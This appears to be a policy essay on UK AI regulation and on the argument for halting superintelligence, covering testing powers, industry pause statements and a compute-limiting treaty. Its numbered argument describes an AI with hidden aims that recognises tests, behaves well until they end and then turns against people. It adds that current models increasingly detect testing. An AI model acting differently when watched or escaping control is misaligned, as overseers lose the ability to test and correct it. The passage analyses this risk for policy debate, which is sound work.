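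The government had already begun to act on part of this. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that ministers would look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control. A week later the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, detailed rules would follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry.

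Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require them to run tests, with penalties for refusing. It could cover a developer anywhere in the world if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Smith objects that Parliament would have little time to examine such wide powers, and that regulation could delay Britain's access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States.

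The complaint about scrutiny is fair. The figures on delays are weaker evidence against testing powers, because Britain had no frontier AI law when companies caused those delays. The figures do show that companies sometimes treat Britain differently, and Britain has no comparable model of its own to use instead.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, shares that worry. In December he told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. This is hard to reconcile with Narayan's promise in October to "legislate wherever necessary", unless the government wants powers over AI in essential services but not a general law on frontier models. In that case, AISI would have a legal means of getting access to some models but would still depend on goodwill for the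 rest.

Britain would find it hard to use even broad powers against a foreign company. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, so Britain could punish them mainly through their British business. A legal power would be most useful as a backup for the rare company that refuses to cooperate, while AISI continued to work by agreement with the others.

### The case for halting superintelligence

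The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute believe that no testing regime can make superintelligence safe with present methods and that governments should stop its development.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent most of its history looking for a theory of how to build superintelligence safely. In 2024 it wound down much of that research and turned to campaigning. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, set out their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which also works on biotechnology and nuclear weapons, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably.

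The argument against relying on tests runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they cannot choose a system's aims precisely or read them from its weights.
2. Many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training.
3. Testers can observe a system only while people are still able to stop it. They need to know what it would do once people could not.
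4. A superintelligent system could recognise a test and behave well until it ended.
5. If such a system then turned against people, they would have no second chance to correct it.

Current models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which gives the fourth step some support. One of the Index's reviewers writes that "detection is not prevention", a related criticism of research that tries to read a model's internal workings.

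Many researchers disagree with the third and fifth steps. They expect a long series of increasingly capable systems, with developers learning from each one how to handle the next, and they hope that AI will do much of the safety research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies that the first system able to overpower people would still be in a new situation, because no earlier test could have offered a real opportunity to do so. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects tests to prove that superintelligence is safe, but it does not show how likely such a system is to have dangerous aims. People who think the chance is small may accept the risk for the sake of new medicines and other benefits.

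A halt would also have to bind every country that could build superintelligence. If only careful developers stopped, the others would take the lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore proposes an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of training and track the chips it needs. Large data centres are hard to hide, which would make the agreement easier to enforce. But a fixed limit on computing power would weaken over time. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, after four years a developer could get the same result with 1/64 of the chips. So the proposal also restricts some research, though those restrictions would be much harder to verify than limits on the use of chips.

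In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three want other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that they have not said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Requiring others to stop too is reasonable for a company that fears losing its lead, but it lets each company continue for as long as any other leading company does. Governments could test how serious the companies are by proposing specific terms.

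Supporters of a ban on superintelligence say it would still allow today's AI and specialised systems, so people would keep many of the benefits. This depends on drawing a line between permitted systems and steps towards superintelligence, but the general-purpose models that help scientists are the same ones that companies are making more capable. Governments would need testers with a legal right to examine models and judge how close they were to the line.
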